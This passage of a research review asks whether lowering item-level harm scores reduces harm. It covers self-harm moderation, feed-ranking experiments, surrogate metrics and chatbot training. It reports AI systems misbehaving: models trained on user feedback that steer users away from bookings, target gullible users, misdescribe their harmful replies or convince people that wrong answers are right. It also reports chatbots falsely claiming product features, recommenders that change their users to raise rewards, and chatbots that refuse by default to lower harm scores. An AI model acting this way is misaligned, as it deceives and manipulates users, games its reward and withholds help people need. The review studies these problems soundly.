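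In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that the judge let through.

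Compared with unfiltered training, filtering may have reduced the harm to the simulated travellers in each conversation. Someone who believes a false confirmation could arrive at the airport without a ticket, which is probably worse than being talked out of the trip. But Williams and colleagues point out that users would probably discover the lies eventually, while the steering seems harder to detect. A developer who saw the lies disappear might release the model and keep it in use for longer, which could increase the total harm.

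Scores and harm diverged more clearly when the researchers tried another remedy, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's results on the public tests. A company relying on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer. Asking the model about its own replies would not have helped much either, because it tended to explain the harmful ones as harmless.

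These results come from simulations with models that are now old and small. The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate replies, and they acknowledge that the setting about harmful advice was unrealistic. But similar behaviour emerged in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, and models targeted gullible users even without being told outright who was gullible. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same period, by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

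The GPT-4o update the following year suggests that the pull towards pleasing users exists in commercial products as well as simulations. The evidence that a harm judge makes the remaining manipulation subtler comes from the booking simulation, not from this update.

### Removing posts that help

Removing a post can also do harm if it was helping someone. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, surveyed 5,294 people in 2022, most of them aged 16 to 24. About 95% had a history of self-harm. The researchers asked participants whether platforms had censored or removed their posts, and how this had affected them at the time.

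| What the post contained, according to its author | Had a post censored or removed | Found it harmful or extremely harmful | Found it helpful or extremely helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% | 1% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% | 3% |

The last two columns cover only people who had lost such a post. They objected much less often when the post did contain self-harm content, which suggests they were not simply hostile to moderation. Half of all respondents said the restrictions that platforms introduced in 2019 had made social media safer, but 79% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated.

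We can't tell from these figures how often platforms remove helpful posts. Marchant and colleagues recruited people through a research register and social media campaigns, and people who had lost a post may have been more inclined to take part. Nobody checked what the posts contained, and a picture that the poster sees as a sign of recovery may still distress someone else. The survey also measured how posters felt, while this report is about harm to people who receive items. The two groups overlap, since 39% of respondents had kept a separate account dedicated to mental health or self-harm recovery. But there is less direct evidence that losing such posts harmed readers than that it harmed posters, and it comes mostly from interviews in which people described online communities as a lifeline.

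Those interviews also suggest that a post can both help and harm the same person. One participant said that keeping a recovery account made them feel less alone but also kept them "caught up with mental illness as my identity" and brought out a competitive streak.

People whose posts are removed may keep posting in a disguised form. After Instagram banned hashtags that promote eating disorders, users altered the spelling. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examined more than two million posts from this community and found that altered spellings became more common over time and moved further from the originals. Posts with more heavily altered spellings received more likes, and newcomers who used such spellings stayed active for longer.

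A platform that counted only posts under the original hashtags would have concluded that the ban worked, even though part of the community had moved to names that outsiders were less likely to search for. The move may have protected people who would otherwise have come across the posts by accident. The disguised spellings might have strengthened the sense of belonging among those who followed the community to its new hashtags, but it is just as plausible that the most committed members used the strangest spellings and would have stayed anyway. The study is good evidence that people evade a ban, but it did not measure anyone's health, so it is only weak evidence that the ban made them worse off.

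People who write about recovery also disguise their hashtags. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) lists hashtags that TikTok users had altered to avoid moderation, along with the ordinary hashtags that appeared beside them. Of 61 uses of "#anarecovry", 55 appeared with "#recovery", as did 69 of 138 uses of "#edrecocery" and fewer than 10 of 39 uses of "#edtt". Some users may add a recovery hashtag to disguise a post that promotes anorexia. But if many of the posts are sincere, someone looking for support has to learn the same kind of altered hashtags as someone looking for tips on starving, and may find those tips along with the support.

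A post blurred behind a warning is still available to anyone who wants to see it. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, two studies of Instagram's warning screens, 80% to 85% of participants uncovered the image or said they wanted to. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to avoid the image. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) repeated the test with a series of screened images among neutral and pleasant ones. Most people uncovered the first, many kept going, and vulnerable people were again no more cautious.

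A platform that treats a blurred post as dealt with would therefore overestimate how much exposure it had prevented. Blurring could even increase exposure for some people. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 36% said a warning specifically about self-harm would make them more likely to open a post, and 35% said less likely. People don't always do what they say they would, though, and a screen at least gives those who are wary of such posts a choice.

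### The case for taking posts down

The same survey also strongly supports removing posts. About three-quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said that seeing self-harm content online had led them to injure themselves more severely. Only 1.5% of respondents said that seeing or sharing it improved their mood, while 35% said it worsened their mood and 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. If the posts caused even a small part of the reported injury, preventing it could easily justify a good deal of distress among authors. But these answers concern self-harm content in general and may not apply to stories of recovery.

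Other research supports this. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* cites two systematic reviews that found harmful effects from both sharing and viewing images of self-harm, but notes that social media can also support recovery and provide help from peers. In *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021) searched almost three decades of research and found only 19 studies that met their criteria, four of which focused on images.

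A platform might also be able to remove the worst material without losing the support. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on three platforms, using 2.6 million tweets, almost 15,000 TikTok videos and about 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. TikTok blocked searches for some terms, and Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders in 2018. Twitter, now X, was more lenient. People vented their feelings and received emotional support on all three platforms. But on Twitter, posts that glorified anorexia flourished in closely knit groups with few links to anyone else, while discussion on the other two focused more on recovery.

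Lerman and colleagues conclude that communities can have effective guardrails and still support their members. Their evidence fits this, but the platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, such as the age of their users and how people find one another. Reddit's bans may also have sent some people to Twitter, and Reddit would then look healthier partly because those people had left. Comparing platforms at roughly the same time doesn't show whether a person got better or moved elsewhere.

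Human moderators face the same conflict in individual posts. The professional forum moderators in *I Want to Be Stepping in More* said that people in a suicidal crisis have to disclose it to get help, but that details such as a method can endanger other readers. So they edited or removed some posts, often reluctantly. Editing out the method but leaving the request for help can protect both the person posting and the readers. A system that can only keep or remove the whole post has to put one or the other at risk.

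*Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* also cites research linking exposure to such content with more self-harm in some people and with resisting the urge in others. The study suggests that people with better control of their emotions and a stronger wish to recover are more likely to treat the content as a deterrent. It also warns that poorly moderated groups can normalise self-harm or turn it into a competition. Any single flagging threshold for recovery posts will be too strict for some readers and too lenient for others.

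### When a chatbot refuses

A chatbot can block help by refusing to discuss a subject. A refusal with a hotline number usually gets a very low harm score, so a company that minimises those scores has a reason to make its chatbot refuse whenever it is in doubt.

Lowering a reply's harm score can leave a person worse off if it also removes help they would otherwise have received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in distress write to a chatbot. If it answers them all in full, 5 receive a reply that does them 10 units of harm and the other 95 receive one that does them 1 unit of good. Refusing everyone prevents 50 units of harm but loses 95 units of good, and a harm score that can't go below zero reflects only the prevented harm. Refusing would be the better policy if each helpful answer did only 0.3 units of good, because the loss would then be 28.5 units. It would also be better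 if most of the people went on to get equally good help from someone else.

It is uncertain how many people would follow a chatbot's referral to a support service, but Marchant and colleagues asked a similar question about social media, where platforms direct people who search for self-harm content to sources of support. About a third of respondents had contacted one of the professional services, and some of those contacts may have prevented serious harm. But roughly half felt that the services were not relevant to them, and 80% said they would be more likely to seek or accept help through a messaging or texting service than through a helpline. People who confide in a chatbot have already chosen to write rather than call, so a refusal that offers only a phone number may fail to reach some who would have accepted help in writing.

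## How often do item-level measures point the right way?

Most of the reversals described so far come from a drug trial, simulations and invented numbers. They show that harm can rise while a harm score falls, but not how often this happens. Finding out would take a large collection of changes to feeds or chatbots, each measured early and again much later.

Companies have the largest collections of randomised tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. A platform with over 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 randomised tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months. The companies care more about results over a quarter or a year, so they have to use early results to judge whether a change will improve the later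 ones.

### Early and late results

The workshop's participants largely agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short run and the long run. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the company would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any test in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Effects do change in size. In one Pinterest test, a gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

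At Netflix, 95% agreement means that ten of the 200 tests would have led to a different decision. Some of the ten may not be reversals, because an effect that was clear after two weeks might have become too small to detect. But agreement is easy when a change does nothing. If 160 of the 200 tests had shown no clear effect at either point (an invented figure), the ten disagreements would be a quarter of the tests that did show one.

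Long tests are also unrepresentative of tests in general. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large, and that they reserve the longest tests for the most important changes. Systematic public evidence is therefore scarce. The participants still thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting to write about.

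A bigger limitation is that these tests mostly compare a measure with its own later value, such as visits in the first week with visits six months later. A harm score and a person's distress are different quantities, so one can improve while the other gets worse, even if the effect on each keeps the same direction over time. Similarly, the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues stayed more engaging all month but didn't improve users' emotional health.

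### When early activity misleads

Sigerson and colleagues list three situations in which reversals are more common: games that raise revenue at first but drive players away, certain pricing tests, and changes in how much weight a ranking system gives to the quality or relevance of content. Demoting items with high harm scores is close to the third.

In the longest example, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked without some of its quality scores, the most important of which were for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After one month, this group was more active than other users and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. YouTube made the opposite change, demoting videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group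 without the change.

In both cases the item scores predicted long-term use better than early activity did. A company that relied on the first month's figures would have dropped its quality scores and lost users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that participants at an earlier industry workshop also generally believed that many quality scores increase retention (people continuing to use a platform), even though high-quality items often attract fewer clicks. So the main exceptions to the industry's rule strengthen the case for scoring items, at least when the score detects clickbait.

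But nobody in these examples measured whether users were better off. People may have kept using Facebook because they found it more worthwhile, which would be a benefit, but a teenager who scrolls until two every morning also counts as retained. More activity can even mean worse service. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, and only gradually came back less often.

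The companies' experience is therefore good evidence that early use predicts later use, and reasonable evidence that removing clickbait doesn't drive users away from a platform. To learn whether lower item scores improve anything else about people's lives, researchers need to run experiments and survey the participants.

### Changing feeds and asking people

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisanship, and gave it one point for each attitude it expressed. Posts with four or more points made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension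 moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees before and after.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule. An extension hid every post and comment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with a toxicity score above 0.3. A score of 0.3 roughly means that three in ten raters would call the item toxic. The hidden items were about 7% of what the platforms tried to show.

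In the largest experiment, run with help from Facebook's engineers, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, pages and groups who shared the user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). The rule depended only on the source, so it treated a like-minded cousin's holiday photos the same as the cousin's political posts.

Two experiments from 2026 ran for longer than the one on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. One of its five ranking systems added up scores for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, subtracted scores for insults and moral outrage, and reordered posts by the result. The other experiment, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets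 outsiders build feeds. Researchers assigned people to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or one that demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often.

| Experiment | People and duration | Change in what they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 people, 7 days | 91% fewer | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 people, 7 days | 23% more | 2.5 degrees colder |
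| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 people, 6 weeks | Average toxicity 73% lower | Users' own posts 25% to 30% less toxic on Twitter and Facebook |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 people, 3 months | Like-minded sources cut from 54% to 36% of views | No measurable change in eight political attitudes |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, all five systems | 9,386 people, 6 months | Varied by system | Polarisation 0.027 standard deviations lower |
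| Northwestern University | 2,000 people, 8 weeks | Less toxic content than in the engagement feed | More accurate sense of what others consider appropriate |

(The numbers of people include the control groups.)

None of these experiments found that demoting hostile or toxic posts made people more hostile. Several found small improvements, some of them uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. That finding is more credible because promoting such posts produced the opposite result, and because about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

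The extra time people spent on unfiltered sites is also unlikely to have cancelled out the reduction in toxicity from removing toxic posts. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three filtered platforms and 1.8 more minutes on other sites, where the extension hid nothing. They still spent about 47 minutes a day on the filtered platforms.

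This would have cost the platforms money. Facebook users, for example, saw 27% fewer adverts. The loss was steady over the six weeks, but that doesn't show whether it would last, because activity in Facebook's group with fewer quality scores took more than a month to fall below that of other users. On Bluesky, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed.

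### Why some rules worked and others didn't

A small sample can't explain the null result on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight attitudes. For affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, they calculated that they could detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations in their sample. That is smaller than the effect in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

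A more likely explanation is that their rule removed the wrong content. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political, and cutting like-minded sources by a third reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. Piccardi and colleagues instead started from attitudes they thought would damage feelings between the parties. Demoting posts that expressed those attitudes had already reduced hostility in an earlier laboratory test. A score works better when it measures whatever causes the harm. With vaccine headlines, too, an implied danger to health predicted the damage better than falsity did.

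Toxicity scores meet this standard only partly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw a hateful post without swearing and others a post with swearing but no hate. A toxicity score can be high for both. People found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read others like it. They found the post with swearing more entertaining than its neutral equivalent and did not ask for more money. People who saw more toxic posts were also 18% more likely to open the comments, so a platform that treated clicks as a sign of benefit would misjudge the hateful post in particular.

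The size of the change in exposure presumably matters too, although the evidence is less clear. If every hostile post on X had the same effect, the first group's results imply that 23% more of them should have cooled people's feelings by about half a degree. The measured effect was 2.5 degrees. The added posts took the reader's own political side, which may have made them more powerful than the average hostile post. Chance explains the gap just as well, since the confidence interval (0.17 to 4.79 degrees) includes half a degree.

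Many people see little bad content for a rule to remove, which *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives as a reason for promoting good content as well. Its system that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect on polarisation, while the one that also demoted toxic posts reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that demoting toxic posts caused the reduction. A third system, which added news from reliable sources and demoted nothing, reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations.

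Duration doesn't explain why some experiments succeeded and one failed. The experiment on X succeeded within seven days, while the one on Facebook failed after three months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees after several months, no more than the change on X after a week. If each hostile post did a little permanent damage, the longer experiment should have had a much bigger effect. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different scores and the longer one could not alter what people saw on their phones, but it doesn't support the idea that the benefits of a less hostile feed keep accumulating.

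The results depend more clearly on how closely the outcome is tied to the feed. Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys inside the feed itself. In these surveys, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.2 degrees warmer towards the other party, compared with 2.1 in the survey after the experiment. They also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by nearly 4) while scrolling. When the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the previous week, they found no significant difference.

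The direction can also depend on the outcome a researcher picks. Across all five systems in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, even as polarisation fell. The decline came mainly from the system that added news and the one that replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read, or that the changes displaced posts people valued. The system that reordered existing posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experiences. This is some evidence that platforms trying to lower harm scores would do better to reorder what people already follow than to add unfamiliar material.

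### Why wellbeing seldom moves

The outcome that matters most for this comparison is also the one on which the experiments found least. Like *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues detected no effect on wellbeing, but only 384 people answered their final survey. To detect an average difference of d standard deviations reliably, an experiment needs roughly

people in each group = 16 / d²

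so a survey of 384 people, split into two equal groups, would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations.

Effects that large seem to be rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interaction", it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between people with the new ranking and people who had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on wellbeing. One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, for example, but it is hard to make teenagers happier in general.

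This provides the best argument for item scores, because an imperfect measure that responds clearly may lead to better decisions than a perfect one lost in noise. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, make the argument precise. They judge a short-term measure by how well its observed effect in a test tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome:

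quality = r / √(1 + N/V)

Here r is the correlation, across many tests, between the true effects on the short-term measure and on the long-term outcome. N is the random noise in the new test, and V is how much the true effects on the short-term measure vary between tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wellbeing survey has an r of 0.9 and noise eight times V. Its quality is 0.9 / √9, or 0.30. A harm score has an r of only 0.5, but its noise is a quarter of V, so its quality is about 0.45, and the company would make better decisions using it. With 100 times as many people in the test, the noise in both measures falls by a factor of 100, which raises the survey's quality to 0.87 and the harm score's to only 0.50. A small platform could therefore be right to rely on item scores even if a very large one would do better with the survey.

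The calculation depends on knowing r. Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google estimated the quantities behind it from 307 past tests of a recommender system for which the company had recorded the long-term outcome. A platform that has never measured wellbeing has no such record, and its r could be zero or negative. The method also assumes that a new test resembles the old ones. Participants in the 2026 workshop warned that what a company learns from tests of notifications may be misleading for tests of ranking. One also warned that teams may game a measure. For instance, if return visits after seven days have predicted long-term use in the past, a team could raise them by sending a notification every seventh day.

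An average effect close to zero might also hide a serious effect on some people. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 subgroup effects and found none that were significant, but they grouped people by characteristics such as political views and digital literacy, not by mental health. Participants in the earlier workshop disagreed about how often ranking changes affect some groups much more than others. If a change left 2% of users half a standard deviation worse off and did nothing to the rest, average wellbeing would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. A company would need about 160,000 people in each arm of an experiment to detect that reliably, but only about 64 in each arm if it already knew who the 2% were and tested only them.

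## Can a system be optimised for its effect on the person?

A company could optimise its system for an outcome, such as less distress after three months, instead of for lower harm scores. Researchers have proposed several methods that move in this direction. The most cautious still counts items but lets users decide which were bad, while the most ambitious trains a system on what happens to people afterwards.

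### A limit on unwanted videos

Rejecting a video doesn't always stop a platform from showing it to you again. In a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, about 8% of the users who had rejected or reported anything later saw a video they had already flagged. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) used this data in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* to test *conformal risk control*, a technique that limits the share of a person's recommendations that they would flag as unwanted.

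The method gives each video a score, such as the predicted chance that the user won't flag it, and removes every video below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the platform takes n past cases that it did not use to train the ranking system. It works out the average share R of recommendations that users would have flagged at each cut-off, and picks the lowest cut-off for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

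Here α is the highest share of unwanted videos the platform will accept. The 1/(n + 1) term allows for one new user who would flag everything. With 1,000 past cases and α at 1%, R can be at most 0.9%. If new users resemble past ones, the expected share then stays at or below α, even if the ranking system is poor.

Removing videos shortens the list, and a platform would have to remove everything to show no unwanted videos at all. De Toni and colleagues therefore filled the gaps with videos that the user had seen before and not flagged. In their tests, the refilled lists matched what people watched better than the shortened ones did. When the method could reuse any unflagged video, the share of unwanted videos exceeded the limit, because users flagged some of the reused videos the second time. The share stayed within the limit once the method reused only videos that the user hadn't skipped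 immediately.

This is still an item-level objective. Every flag counts equally, and the method assumes that people's tastes stay the same. The limit also applies to the average across users, so an α of 1% would allow one user in ten to receive 10% unwanted videos if the others received none. Refilling the list could increase repetition. A teenager who watches dieting videos to the end and never flags them might get the same ones again.

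Unlike a platform's rules, flags record the user's own judgement, but people seldom use them. Even among users who flagged something, about 60% flagged no more than one video in a thousand.

### Weighting risk by vulnerability

A second method takes the person's condition into account. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a formula called RankAid for people who may be suicidal:

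score = max(0, relevance − a × v × risk + b × v × benefit)

Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). Risk and benefit describe the item, also from 0 to 1, and a and b set how strongly the formula adjusts the ranking. When v is 0, the ranking doesn't change.

In an invented example, a bleak film has a relevance of 0.80, a risk of 0.9 and a benefit of 0.1, while a comedy has 0.65, 0.1 and 0.8. With a and b both at 0.2, the bleak film ranks first for a stable user, by 0.80 to 0.65. The two films tie when v reaches 0.5, and in an extreme crisis the comedy ranks first, by 0.79 to 0.64.

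Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They prompted a language model to act as a psychologist and rate the risk and benefit of nearly 3,900 films. It classed the thriller *Copycat* as harmful and *Toy Story* as therapeutic. The researchers then simulated a crisis by raising v for every user. Films rated harmful fell from 9.2% of the top ten recommendations to none once v reached 0.56. At a v of 1, the standard measure of how well the ranking matched people's actual ratings had fallen by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150.

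No patient took part, and nobody watched a film. The ranking and the count of harmful films both relied on the language model's labels, so the fall to zero mainly confirms that the formula removes what it penalises. The experiment did not test whether *Toy Story* helps a suicidal person or whether a serious film about despair makes them worse. RankAid also penalises the twentieth bleak film no more than the first.

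### Predicting an outcome before it arrives

Neither method measures how the person is doing later. A company that waits a year for every result learns very slowly, but it could try to predict the result from early signs. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several of these signs, called surrogates, into one prediction.

The method needs two sets of data. One follows people until their long-term outcome is known, without any experiment. The other comes from the experiment and contains only early measures. From the first set, the researcher estimates

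μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome Y among people with early measures s and background x. The researcher then calculates μ for everyone in the experiment:

estimated effect = average μ with the change − average μ without it

Suppose past data show that each extra hour of sleep a night goes with wellbeing 0.10 standard deviations higher a year later, and each one-point fall in body dissatisfaction with wellbeing 0.08 higher. A new ranking system adds 0.1 hours of sleep and lowers dissatisfaction by 0.25 points. The index predicts a gain of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 standard deviations. (These numbers are invented too.)

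The prediction is correct under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that the people with and without the change are comparable, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* means that, once the researcher knows someone's early measures and background, knowing whether they received the change doesn't help predict their outcome. This fails if the new ranking also leads people to see less of their friends and no early measure captures that. *Comparability* means that the same early measures predict the same outcome in both sets of data.

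Athey and colleagues give an example of how the prediction can fail. In past data on informative adverts, people who clicked were more likely to buy. A company that uses clicks as its only surrogate would overrate a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would reduce the error.

The index can also mislead if an early measure and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, such as a bad month. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for such cases.

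Checking whether the assumptions hold requires an experiment whose long-term results are already known, because the two sets of data alone are not enough. Athey and colleagues used a Californian job-training programme with four sites. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters, using the other three sites to link early results to later ones. The prediction came close to the directly measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the measured effect.

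*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reported similar success with revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a targeting policy trained directly on the first months' revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice.

Employment and revenue are easier cases than wellbeing, because the early measure is usually the same quantity as the later one. The simplest estimate of the later effect, which Sigerson and colleagues call an "autosurrogate", is the early effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. In the Pinterest test where a 7% gain in daily users shrank to 2.5%, the factor would have been about 0.36. A platform cannot calculate a factor for converting clicks into wellbeing if it has never recorded anyone's wellbeing.

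### Training on consequences

A surrogate index can help a company choose between two finished versions of a product. Reinforcement learning goes further and uses later results to adjust the system itself. The usual objective is a discounted sum,

r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + …

where each r is the reward at one step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. At 0, only the current step matters. The method by Chee and colleagues, which chooses films for the tastes they produce, also looks beyond the current step.

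Chatbot training usually asks for a rating at the end of a conversation, when the rater can only guess what will follow. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let the rater see a simulated outcome first. They call this *hindsight simulation*, and for a chatbot that advises shoppers it works as follows:

1. A simulated shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks about three models. The chatbot has the full specifications, but the shopper doesn't.
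2. The chatbot answers, and the shopper chooses a model or buys nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the shopper discovers that the television isn't 8K after all.
4. A simulated rater, who now knows the outcome, compares two such conversations and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to reply as it did in the preferred conversation.

Ordinary training skips the third step. The rating then depends on what the shopper expects, and a chatbot can raise expectations by claiming that a television is 8K when it isn't. Such a claim doesn't improve the rating once the rater learns the truth. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so what the chatbot says can't directly bias its prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore works even if the simulator makes mistakes. That seems too strong, because a chatbot could still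 learn to steer people towards products that the simulator consistently overrates.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training with 200 real people across ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
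| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if they bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement, divided by the price the shopper paid. A company that collected only the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. That chatbot also did slightly better than the original model on tests of sycophancy and made-up facts, although it had been trained only on shopping.

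This is good evidence that ratings improve when people know the outcome. But the outcome followed from a single decision, and it was a fact about a product that the simulator could look up. No simulator can look up how a fortieth low-calorie recipe will affect a particular teenager. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need more adaptive simulation.

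### How many people it takes

Without a reliable simulator, a company would have to learn from real outcomes, which are slow and noisy. The earlier rule of thumb, 16 / d² people in each group, rounds up a standard formula that Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives in full. At the usual threshold of significance, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes

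2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² = 39,200 people in each arm

and an effect of half that size needs four times as many. A platform with 10 million users could run 127 experiments of this size at once if nobody took part in two. That is enough to judge major changes, but far too few to train a ranking system that makes millions of decisions a day.

Tracing an outcome to one item is harder still. Someone who watches 300 videos a week sees 3,900 in three months and then gives one answer about how they feel. If the videos together changed their wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations and contributed equally, each would account for about 0.000005 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 600 billion people in each arm of a trial. Researchers could feasibly estimate the effect of a whole theme, such as dieting, by varying how much of it people see, but they would not learn which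 dieting videos caused the harm.

By the reasoning of Tripuraneni and colleagues, a small platform might rely on harm scores and a very large one on wellbeing surveys. Chou, who works at Netflix, combines the early measure and the outcome instead of choosing between them:

a × effect on the early measure + (1 − a) × effect on the outcome

The best a falls as the experiment grows. With the settings from Chou's simulation, the approximate formula gives the early measure about 93% of the weight at 1,000 people per arm and 21% at 10,000. (The two measures have different scales, so only the direction of the change is informative.)

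### Changing the person to improve the score

A more basic problem would remain even with better measurement. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward each week based on how satisfied a user says she is with her social life, from 0 to 10. She starts at 4. The chatbot might encourage her to join a choir, where she makes friends, or it might persuade her that friends are overrated and that she has all the company she needs. If she then answers 7 in either case, the chatbot earns the same reward, and the second approach might take fewer conversations.

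*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this kind of shortcut. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can increase its reward by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable. An incentive to change users is *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can *reveal* it, even if the reward stays the same.

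In one of their tests, a simple program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its own future self. Refusing added half a point to its score immediately but took a whole point off in the next round. Programs that learned only from their immediate reward refused, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, because cooperating raised their score in the next round and made them more likely to be copied.

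Cooperation is harmless here, but the equivalent behaviour in a recommender may not be. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which seeing a topic increased people's interest in it, and people who disliked their recommendations came back less often. Replacing the worst recommenders with copies of the best made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change more and the mix of users change faster. Rotating the recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused, did not solve the problem.

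In the simulation, recommendations changed people by design, so it can't show how strong the effect is on a real platform. But the way the incentive appeared should worry companies. A company might train its ranking models only on immediate clicks, then keep the models with the best figures after several months. This selection could favour models that change their users, though nobody designed them to.

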